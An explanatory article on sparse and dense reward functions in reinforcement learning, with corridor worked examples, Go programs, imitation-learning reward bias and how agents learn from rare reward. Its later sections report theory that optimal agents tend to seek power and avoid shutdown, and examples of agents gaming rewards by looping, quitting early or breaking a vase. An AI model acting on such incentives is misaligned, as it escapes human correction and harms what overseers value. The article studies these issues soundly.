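# Sparse and dense reward functions, and what reward sparsity implies about the goals of learned policies

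## Reward, policies and the kinds of sparsity

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play chess and Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems.

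The designer of a training setup has to decide when the agent receives reward. A chess program can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, which is a sparse reward function. It can also receive points for every piece it captures, which makes the reward denser. The choice affects how fast the agent learns and which behaviour scores best. According to some arguments, it also affects whether the trained agent has anything worth calling a goal. These arguments are hard to assess because "sparse" and "goal" each have several meanings.

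### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). The definitions here follow the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, which assigns a number to the move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action.

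The running example is a small corridor with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The agent can step left or right, and stepping left at position 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching position 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "toss a coin at every step". To compare them one needs a score for a whole run, which is the return:

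$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor, where $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight from 0 to 5 collects its single reward on the fifth step, for a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. If it takes one step back along the way, it needs seven steps and gets $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$. Without the discount, both runs would score 1. Sutton and Barto ask students why a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, shows no improvement. The robot gets the same return however long it takes to escape.

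The value function of a policy is the return to expect from each state when the agent follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

From position 0, always going right has a value of about 0.656 and tossing a coin about 0.174. Values at neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

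In words, the value of a state is the average, over what may happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the agent that always goes right, position 4 is worth 1, so position 3 is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, position 2 is worth 0.81, and so on back. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the Bellman optimality equation, which the best achievable values $v_*$ satisfy:

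$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\big]$$

At position 4, going right yields 1 and going left yields $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so going right is better. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy and may have many, all with the same $v_*$.

### What "sparse" can mean

Most literally, sparsity is about how few transitions are rewarded. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of transitions whose reward exceeds some base value, usually zero, and calls an MDP sparse when that share is positive but far below 1. The corridor has ten transitions (two actions at each of five positions) and one of them is rewarded, so its density is 0.1. But density is a poor measure of difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small map with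 101 transitions, three of them leading to the exit, and disabled up to four transitions that gave no reward. Density rose slightly, from 3/101 to at most 3/97, yet an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often.

Delay is a separate property of reward. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call reward temporally sparse when it comes only after a long sequence of actions, as in most games. Delay can be varied on its own, as Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) do in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agent must repeat a ten-symbol sequence backwards. One version of the task gives a fixed fraction of the reward for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end.

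*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) quantifies delay with the credit assignment length, defined at a given point as the smallest $n$ for which the best action yields more reward over the next $n$ steps than any other action would. For an agent at position 0 that will walk right from its second step on, that length is 5, because wasting the first step doesn't change its total reward until the fifth step, when the reward would otherwise have arrived.

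Spatial sparsity, in Vastola and Rajan's terms, means that few actions earn high reward. Their model has an agent chasing a target, with one parameter for how close it must finish and another for how many steps it takes, so the two kinds of sparsity vary separately. Either can occur without the other. A panel of a thousand buttons, one of which pays at once, is spatially sparse and involves no delay. A long walk that ends with a payment proportional to the distance covered has delay, but nearly every outcome earns something. (In their model the small target causes the severe slowdown in learning, and the delay does comparatively little harm.)

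Delayed and sparse rewards are easy to confuse because many familiar tasks have both. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confuses them. They point out that when reward is merely delayed, actions may affect the outcome all the time, but with a lag, whereas when it is sparse, most actions don't affect the outcome.

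Counting non-zero rewards is not enough to judge sparsity, as one common reward function shows. Designers often give −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal; Sutton and Barto mention this as the usual choice for mazes. Every transition then has a non-zero reward, but a step towards the goal gets the same reward as a step away from it. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares this scheme with two others for a robot arm reaching for a target: one gives a reward only on contact, and a "guiding" one also subtracts the remaining distance at every step. The three schemes look like this in the corridor if every episode ends at position 5.

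| Reward function | Right from 2 | Left from 2 | Non-zero transitions | Credit assignment length at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on reaching 5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 | 5 |
| −1 per step until 5 | −1 | −1 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 1 on reaching 5, otherwise minus the remaining distance | −2 | −4 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The −1 scheme is dense, like the guiding reward, when measured by the share of non-zero transitions. It is slightly worse than rewarding only the goal when measured by credit assignment length. An agent that walks directly to the goal and one that dawdles both receive −1 on each of the first five steps, so their totals don't differ until the sixth, when the direct agent has already finished.

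In fact the −1 scheme and the goal-only scheme set the same task. A run of $k$ steps has the return $G_{\text{goal}} = 0.9^{k-1}$ under the goal-only reward. Under −1 per step it has

$$G_{\text{step}} = -(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{k-1}) = -10 + 9 \times 0.9^{k-1} = -10 + 9\,G_{\text{goal}}$$

The relation also holds for a run that never arrives, which scores 0 under one scheme and −10 under the other, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Vasan and colleagues describe −1 per step as "an extreme form of sparse reward", because the reward never changes and only the length of the run distinguishes good behaviour from bad. But Molinghen and Lenaerts's definition excludes a reward of −1 per step. It requires a positive density, and if −1 is the base reward, the density is zero because no transition pays more than the base.

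Researchers generally use "sparse" the way Vasan and colleagues do. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) calls a taxi game sparse although every action gives a reward of −1 and only completing the trip gives 20. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about aligning crystals automatically, also calls a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the end sparse. This usage fits a definition in which a reward function is sparse if it is zero or another constant, and so uninformative, except on a few states or transitions. A dense reward function gives varying, informative rewards at most steps.

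"Informative" can be made precise. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, begin from the observation that adding a constant to every reward removes all the zeros and helps the agent not at all, whereas subtracting the distance to the goal does help. They propose to measure information sparsity instead. An MDP is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if, for every policy $\pi_0$ with which learning might begin,

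$$\mathcal{I}^{\pi_0}(A; Z \mid S) \le \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is the action, $Z$ the return that follows and $S$ the state. The left-hand side is the mutual information between action and return: how much knowing a beginner's action improves a guess at its eventual return. In the corridor this quantity is the same for the goal-only reward and for −1 per step, because each return is a fixed rescaling of the other.

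The example of the added constant assumes that all episodes have the same length or never end. Sutton and Barto give the endless case as an exercise, in which adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and changes nothing else. They then ask about episodes that can end early. In the corridor, a run of $k$ steps with $c$ added to every reward returns $10c + (1 - 9c) \times 0.9^{k-1}$. Once $c$ exceeds 1/9, the second term is negative, so longer runs return more and the best policy is never to reach position 5.

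Malegaonkar and colleagues directly compared the effects of reward frequency and reward content. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid by probing, and each step off the path sent them back to the start. With reward for success alone, RetNet, a type of memory network, succeeded in 16% of evaluation runs. Extra rewards for progress along the path raised the success rate to 75%. When the extra rewards were instead for re-entering tiles the agent already knew, and were designed to come just as often, the success rate was 7%, although the best policy was still to finish the path. Each of these distracting rewards was 1/128 the size of a progress reward. Their small size makes the drop below 16% more striking, but it also means the comparison between 75% and 7% does not isolate the effect of content.

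### Dense reward and shaped reward

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to a task reward to speed up learning. A reward can be dense without shaping, because density depends on the rewards the agent receives, not on how they were chosen. Sutton and Barto mention a walking robot that receives reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion, and a bioreactor whose reward is the rate at which it makes the wanted chemical. In both cases, the total reward measures what the designer wants. Shaping also doesn't always produce a dense reward. A bonus of 0.1 for stepping from position 2 to position 3 would shape the corridor's reward, but eight of the ten transitions would still give zero reward. Shaping and density often coincide, as in *MDP Playground* (2019), a testbed with an option to give part of the reward for completing part of a required sequence.

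The distinction matters because shaping introduces rewards for things the designer does not want for their own sake. Sutton and Barto advise against this because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They say the designer should use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses an optimisation program to choose a separate reward for every state, the extreme case of a dense reward function. All the intermediate rewards were negative, which keeps the agent from preferring them to the goal. Learning was much slower with a second reward function that was just as dense but gave the best action almost the same value as the next best. Potential-based shaping, a special form of dense reward, adds only the discounted change in some function of the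 state, so it doesn't change the optimal policies.

### Terminal states, terminal goals and success metrics

A terminal state is where an episode ends. Its value is always zero, because no reward follows it. A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas it pursues an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else. A terminal state need not be a terminal goal. In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright and the episode ends when the pole falls, so a good policy avoids the terminal state. The difference is easy to miss in the corridor, because position 5 both ends the episode and earns the reward.

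The word "goal" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean a success metric, the measure that training uses to score behaviour. Sutton and Barto use this sense in their reward hypothesis, which states that all we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In everyday speech, a goal is more often a target state, which the agent steers the world towards. Terminal and instrumental goals are both target states. For example, an agent whose terminal goal is to reach position 5 has to pass through position 3, and may adopt reaching position 3 as an instrumental goal.

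Training on a success metric tends to produce a policy whose targets score well on that metric, but the definitions do not guarantee that the targets match the metric. A policy maps states to action probabilities, and this mapping does not include the reward function. Once training stops, the policy runs just as well without the reward function.

This leaves three questions, each needing its own kind of evidence. The first is which policies are optimal for a given reward function, which mathematics can answer. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to always go right. The second is what an observer can infer from behaviour. An agent that goes right from all five positions acts as if it wanted to be at position 5. It also acts as if it wanted to end the episode as soon as possible by any means, since always going right is also optimal for a reward of −1 per step. The third is what the trained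 network represents. It might encode position 5 and predict how far away it is, or it might output "right" whatever the input, and no behavioural test on these five positions could distinguish the two.

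## What an optimal agent does when few states carry reward

Suppose an agent has learned an optimal policy for its reward function. When reward is sparse, nearly everything the agent does follows from how value spreads from the few rewarded states to the others.

### How value spreads back from the reward

Value iteration is a standard way to compute optimal values. It starts with every value at zero, and in each sweep it updates all states at once using the Bellman optimality equation. In the corridor, with a reward of 1 for reaching position 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values change as follows.

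| Sweep | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A sixth sweep does not change the values. A position $d$ steps from the reward has value $0.9^{d-1}$, and the optimal policy steps towards the higher value.

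Away from the reward, the Bellman equation has no reward term. With deterministic moves it shrinks to

$$v_*(s) = \gamma \max_{s'} v_*(s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states one step away. So an unrewarded state has value only as a means. Position 3 is worth 0.9 because position 4 is next to it, and a wall between the two would reduce positions 0 to 3 to zero. If the agent also earned 0.2 for each entry into position 3, that position would still be worth visiting behind the wall.

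Discounting, which makes the shortest path best, can also make a risky path better than a safe one. Suppose a safe route takes five steps and a shortcut takes three but sometimes ends in a pit, with no reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe route returns 0.6561 and a successful shortcut returns 0.81, so the shortcut is better if it succeeds more than 81% of the time. An optimal agent will therefore accept almost a one-in-five chance of never arriving to save two steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it will accept about a one-in-fifty chance.

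Without discounting, an optimal agent no longer prefers to reach reward sooner. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), a varied group of chess agents receives reward only for the result of the game, with a discount factor of 1. A certain checkmate in three moves is therefore worth the same as a certain checkmate in sixty.

Ties also occur with discounting. An agent that has to cross a grid to the opposite corner, three squares right and three squares up, has 20 shortest routes. Each returns $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, and so does any random mixture of them. Which shortest route a trained agent takes depends on details such as the network's starting weights and which route the agent happened to find first, rather than on the reward function.

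### What the reward leaves out

If a vase stands on one of the 20 routes and breaking it affects neither the reward nor the number of steps, the agent is indifferent between that route and the other 19. If every route around the vase takes two extra steps, the optimal agent breaks it, because a detour lowers the return to $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$. The reward function doesn't favour damage, but it assigns no value to the vase, so the agent breaks it for any increase in return, however small.

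The game of Go has a measurable score that the usual reward ignores. Players count their territory at the end, and the second player typically gets 7.5 points as compensation, but a win by half a point is still a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which earns reward only for the result. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that such a program has no explicit incentive to win by more points or in fewer moves.

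In May 2017 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point (Future of Go Summit, *Day 1*, 2017). DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not its margin (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). One narrow win is weak evidence of this, since a strong opponent could also have kept the game close.

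The better evidence comes from Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, who trained Go programs for the smaller 9×9 board. They model the probability of winning as an S-shaped function of the number of bonus points $x$ given to the player:

$$\sigma_s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta_s(\alpha_s + x))}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the player's expected lead in position $s$, and $\beta_s$ grows with the certainty of that estimate. If $\beta_s = 1$, one extra point raises the probability of winning a level game from 50% to 73%, but it adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point for a player nine points ahead. A program that maximises this probability has almost no reason to take the extra point with such a lead, and will give up several points for a slightly safer position.

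SAI can evaluate moves as if it had lost some or all of its lead, which puts it back on the steep part of the curve. Morandin and colleagues compared it with Leela Zero, a program that learns only from wins and losses. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games against a weak version of SAI. The strongest version of SAI, set to seek points, won 194 of 200 against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

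The two programs also differ in their networks and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the objective. Another of their experiments comes closer, because it changes only what the search maximises. When three strong SAI networks played White against the weak opponent and maximised the probability of winning, they won 97.2% of games, by 7.5 points on average. When they evaluated every position as if the game were level, which made them pursue every point, they won only 80.8% of games, but by about 31 points. Points and safety conflict, and a win-only reward always favours safety.

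Using the score as the reward would create the opposite problem. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) warns that a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. For example, a 10% chance of winning by 60 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5 has an expected score of 1.5, which is higher than the 0.5 from a certain half-point win.

KataGo, the program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, has a compromise between the two. For a final score difference $x$, its search maximises the expected value of

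$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search, so the term rewards doing better than expected. The arctangent levels off, so huge margins add little. Wu set $c$ to 0.5 and later to 0.4. With either value, any win is worth more than any loss.

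With the extra term, an optimal agent would still sometimes accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for points, which an optimal agent for the win-only reward would never do. On a full 19×19 board with $c = 0.4$, finishing ten points above the prediction adds about 0.12 to the utility. A fall of six percentage points in the probability of winning subtracts the same amount, since losing instead of winning lowers the utility by 2. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

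### Details that change the goal

Small changes to a sparse reward function, such as letting the agent collect the reward more than once, can change the best policy completely. In the original corridor, the episode ends at position 5. Suppose instead that the episode continues, and that stepping right at position 5 keeps the agent there and earns another 1 each time. Position 5 is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the best policy is to go there and keep stepping right. If the agent earns the reward only when it arrives from position 4, the best policy is to move back and forth between positions 4 and 5, which earns 1 every two steps. If the episode continues but the agent can collect the reward only once, every action is optimal afterwards because there is no more reward to gain.

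All these agents walk right from position 0 in the same way, and all of them would lose reward if they were switched off before arriving. After arriving, the agent that stays at position 5 would still lose future reward worth 10 if it were switched off, while the agent that has already collected a one-time reward would lose nothing.

It also matters whether the agent has more than one way to end the episode. In the corridor, a reward only at the goal and a penalty of 1 per step rank policies in the same order, but this depends on position 5 being the only exit. Finishing a 30-step task with a penalty of 1 per step, no discount and no bonus for success returns −30. If the agent can also end the episode in two steps by falling down a hole, falling returns −2, so the optimal agent heads for the hole. With a reward for success alone, falling would return 0 and finishing would return something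 positive, so the optimal agent would finish the task.

Without discounting, a bonus for finishing fixes this if it exceeds 28, but the required bonus depends heavily on the discount. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalties for 30 steps add up to −9.58 and those for two steps to −1.9. The gap is smaller than before, but a bonus on the thirtieth step is discounted to 0.047 of its value, so it has to exceed 163. If a designer tested a bonus of 50 without discounting and then introduced this discount, quitting would become the best policy again.

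Positive rewards at every step cause the reverse problem. In the corridor, adding a large enough constant to every reward made it best never to arrive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports both problems in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the classifier's estimate that an action came from the expert. One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. Since the reward after the episode ends is implicitly zero, the agent does better by keeping the episode going, a tendency known as survival bias. Another common reward, $\log D$, is never positive, so the agent does better by ending the episode early.

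Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An ideal classifier gives $D = 1/2$ for the move from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ for the move to the goal and $D = 0$ for the move back, which the expert never makes. With $-\log(1-D)$ in base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the loop returns 1.06, so the agent earns more reward by looping than by imitating the expert.

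In an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every action. The agent earned the same positive reward at every step and got no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is much of the task. On simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the classifier can judge whether the expert would stop.

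*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards which can take either sign are unbiased and overcome both problems. Earlier results from Kostrikov and colleagues suggest that such rewards are not always enough. One that they tested was mostly negative early in training, when the classifier easily detects the agent's clumsy actions, and agents then commonly learned to end their episodes early.

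### Why concentrated reward favours keeping options open

An agent with a known sparse reward has no use for options in themselves. The corridor agent goes to position 5 and ignores everything else. Options matter when we ask what optimal agents do across many possible reward functions, for instance when an observer knows the environment but not where the reward is.

Suppose an agent must choose between left and right, and cannot come back. Left leads to a landing and then to end state A. Right leads to a junction, from which the agent can continue to B, C or D. The agent stays in whichever end state it enters. Someone picks one of the four end states at random and gives it a reward of 1 per step. Left is optimal only if the reward is at A, so right is optimal three times in four.

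Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this observation into a theory. They define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, of what an optimal agent could achieve from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

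$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ now, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

From the junction, the agent can reach the reward if it is at B, C or D. It then collects 1 per step from the next step on, which is worth $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front cancels this to 1, so the junction's POWER is 3/4. By the same calculation, the landing's is 1/4. From the starting point, the agent can reach all four end states, but one step later, so its POWER there is $\gamma$, or 0.9. Both choices therefore reduce POWER, but going right reduces it less. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking only in comparison with another action.

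If every state instead receives an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the landing's POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction's is 3/4, the average of the best of three. The junction then has one and a half times the landing's POWER, compared with three times when one state has all the reward. The ratio is smaller because even a single option is likely to be decent, and each further option adds less than the one before, whereas each additional reachable state adds the same amount when only one state has reward.

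The time horizon also affects how often the agent goes right. With random rewards on every state, a very short-sighted agent compares only the rewards at the landing and the junction, so it goes right half the time. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the rewards at the end states dominate and the proportion rises to three quarters. With the single reward on an end state, the proportion is three quarters at every discount factor above 0, because no state along the way carries reward.

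The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to any reward function, whether or not it is random or sparse. They concern all the ways of reassigning that function's rewards to different states. If an assignment makes left strictly better than right, then exchanging the rewards of the states on the left with those of matching states on the right makes right strictly better. Each assignment that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so left can never be strictly better in a majority of assignments. This argument holds whenever the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left and some technical conditions are met.

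*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the tendency strengthens with the number of copies. In a small environment with one dead end and three other states where the agent can stay, avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward assignments.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown if one models it as a state the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that dies immediately can reach only a single "game over" state, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most assignments of reward to states, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future therefore avoids dying. Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because fewer states are reachable afterwards. This is consistent with the agent that breaks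 the vase on its way across the grid, because a reward for reaching the far corner quickly may be one of the few reward functions that favour breaking it.

An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a choice of three outcomes, and another leads to a state with a choice of only two of those three. With random rewards, the first state has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But the two shared outcomes take longer to reach through the first state, so going there is optimal only when the third outcome is the best, which happens one time in three.

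The results concern distributions of reward functions and optimal policies, not any one trained agent. If the reward is known to be at A, the agent goes left with certainty, and the figure of three in four doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers choose rewards deliberately rather than at random, but add that rewards without bad power-seeking incentives may be hard to specify. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, so whether trained agents seek power is a separate, empirical question.

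Going right also reveals little about an agent's goal. With independent random rewards, an agent that always picked the worst available end state would go right three times in four as well, because the worst of the four end states is on the right that often.

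## How an agent learns from reward it rarely meets

An agent with an optimal policy heads for the reward from its first step. An untrained agent has to reach the reward by chance before it can learn to do that, and a sparse reward function gives it no guidance until then.

### The wait for the first reward

A beginner that tosses a coin at every step of the corridor needs 30 steps on average to reach position 5. Getting from position $k$ to position $k+1$ for the first time takes $2(k+1)$ steps on average, so a corridor of length $n$ takes

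$$2 + 4 + \dots + 2n = n(n+1)$$

steps. At length 100 that is 10,100 steps, about a hundred times as long as a straight walk.

If every step left instead sends the agent back to position 0, the agent needs $n$ steps right in a row. An agent that chooses by coin toss takes $2^{n+1} - 2$ moves on average to do this. That is 62 moves at length 5 and about 2.1 million at length 20, where the original corridor takes 420. The two corridors have the same optimal policy, the same delay before the reward and the same share of rewarded transitions. They differ in how many of the possible action sequences succeed.

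### A model of learning with a small target

Vastola and Rajan work out the cost of a small target exactly in their pursuit model. In each episode the agent observes some features of a moving target, such as its velocity. It then commits to a sequence of $M$ velocities $u_0, \dots, u_{M-1}$ in $D$-dimensional space, each lasting a time $\Delta t$. These add up to an endpoint, which lies at some distance $\delta$ from where the target ends. The return is

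$$G = g\,(\kappa/2\pi)^{D/2} \exp(-\kappa\,\delta^2/2) \;-\; \frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{2} \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} \lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards finishing near the target, and the last term penalizes effort. The sparsity parameter $\kappa$ sets how near the agent must finish, since only endpoints within about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the target receive much reward. When $\kappa$ is small, the reward rises gradually over a wide region, so an agent can follow the increase from far away. Raising $\kappa$ shrinks that region to a narrow spike around the target.

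The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when a high return follows them. An agent that starts far from the target gets almost no return from any of its attempts, so it has almost nothing to reinforce. Let $d$ be the initial distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint, in a unit that combines the width of the target with the spread of the agent's random exploration. If the target is always in the same place and effort costs little, the learning time for large $d$ grows as

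$$t_* \propto \frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By the exact version of this formula, an agent that starts 4 units away takes 46 times as long to get within a tenth of a unit as one that starts 2 units away. An agent that starts 6 units away takes about 8,700 times as long as one that starts 4 units away.

Extra spatial dimensions have a similar effect. Each one adds an error to $d^2$, so the typical learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $D$. However, learning time hardly changed with the number of time steps, $M$, in one- and two-dimensional simulations with 500 random seeds.

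A milder consequence of the delay is that agents first learn to finish at the target by any path, and only later straighten the path. How fast the endpoint error shrinks depends on both the target reward and the effort penalty, while how fast the differences between individual steps shrink depends only on the effort penalty. Without that penalty, every path to the target would earn the same total reward, so nothing would straighten the agent's route.

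The right exploration noise can prevent the exponential slowdown with distance. Vastola and Rajan derive the best noise for each stage of learning, and with it the learning time grows only with the cube of the distance, though still exponentially with dimension. For an agent 6 units away whose exploration is otherwise small, this makes learning about 16,000 times faster. But the ideal noise lies along the line to the target, which the agent doesn't know, so the result is a benchmark and not a usable method. A similar effect arises on its own when the target varies a lot between episodes. The agent's response to the features temporarily moves away from the correct one, which scatters its endpoints, so it hits the target more often. In this model, a highly variable task can therefore be easier to learn than a fixed one.

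The model makes several simplifications. The agent chooses all its velocities after one observation, its actions never affect the target, its policy is linear, and every time step has its own separate parameters. The equations also describe updates averaged over very many episodes, so there is always some signal, however faint, whereas a real learner may go through its whole training without a single hit. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their results hold in every environment.

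The result about time steps needs particular care because the model's starting conditions keep the spread of endpoints the same for any number of steps. In the corridor with resets, by contrast, lengthening the task by one step halves the share of action sequences that succeed.

Blier and Ollivier (2021) support the result about dimension in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They point out that in a noisy $n$-dimensional environment, the chance of landing within $\varepsilon$ of a given goal shrinks like $\varepsilon^n$, so in six dimensions, halving the tolerance divides the chance by 64. In their six-dimensional test, a standard multi-goal method could no longer learn at all.

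### Why some sparse tasks are easy

Learning algorithms that explore at random nevertheless solve many sparse tasks. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why, using 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of video games, for which they computed every state and transition. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by estimating how well each action would turn out if all later actions were random, then taking the best one. This crude rule also works in the corridor, because an agent that moves by coin toss does better from position 3 than from position 1. PPO, a widely used algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

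Laidlaw and colleagues turn the rule into an algorithm. At each time step, it tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience, or $T^2 A^H$ where

$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right)$$

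Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of continuations that gives at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. $H$ is the effective horizon, and a task is easy when $H$ is much smaller than $T$.

If only one sequence of actions earns anything, $H$ is about as long as $T$. Looking one step ahead would be enough in principle, but the algorithm needs a huge number of random continuations to detect a difference between actions. In the 20-step corridor with resets, even after a correct first step, only one random continuation in 524,288 goes straight to the goal. If every correct action earned 1, $H$ would be small and would barely grow with the length of the task. It would be just as small if the agent received the same total at the end. So delay by itself adds little difficulty, which Vastola and Rajan also found through a very different analysis.

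For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2. In the worst case, a task of that length requires about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across all the environments, estimates based on $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, slightly higher than the 0.77 between the amounts PPO and DQN needed. The estimates were much less reliable for predicting the effect of adding shaping rewards, with a correlation between predicted and actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

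The definition covers only deterministic environments and does not account for generalisation, the transfer of what works in one state to similar states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to stochastic environments and introduces an algorithm that generalises. However, PPO or DQN still succeeded in some environments where the new algorithm failed.

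$H$ also depends on how the agent explores. An agent that starts with a policy learned from human data may find the reward far more often than one that starts with a random policy. This is one reason pretrained language models can learn from a reward for the final answer alone.

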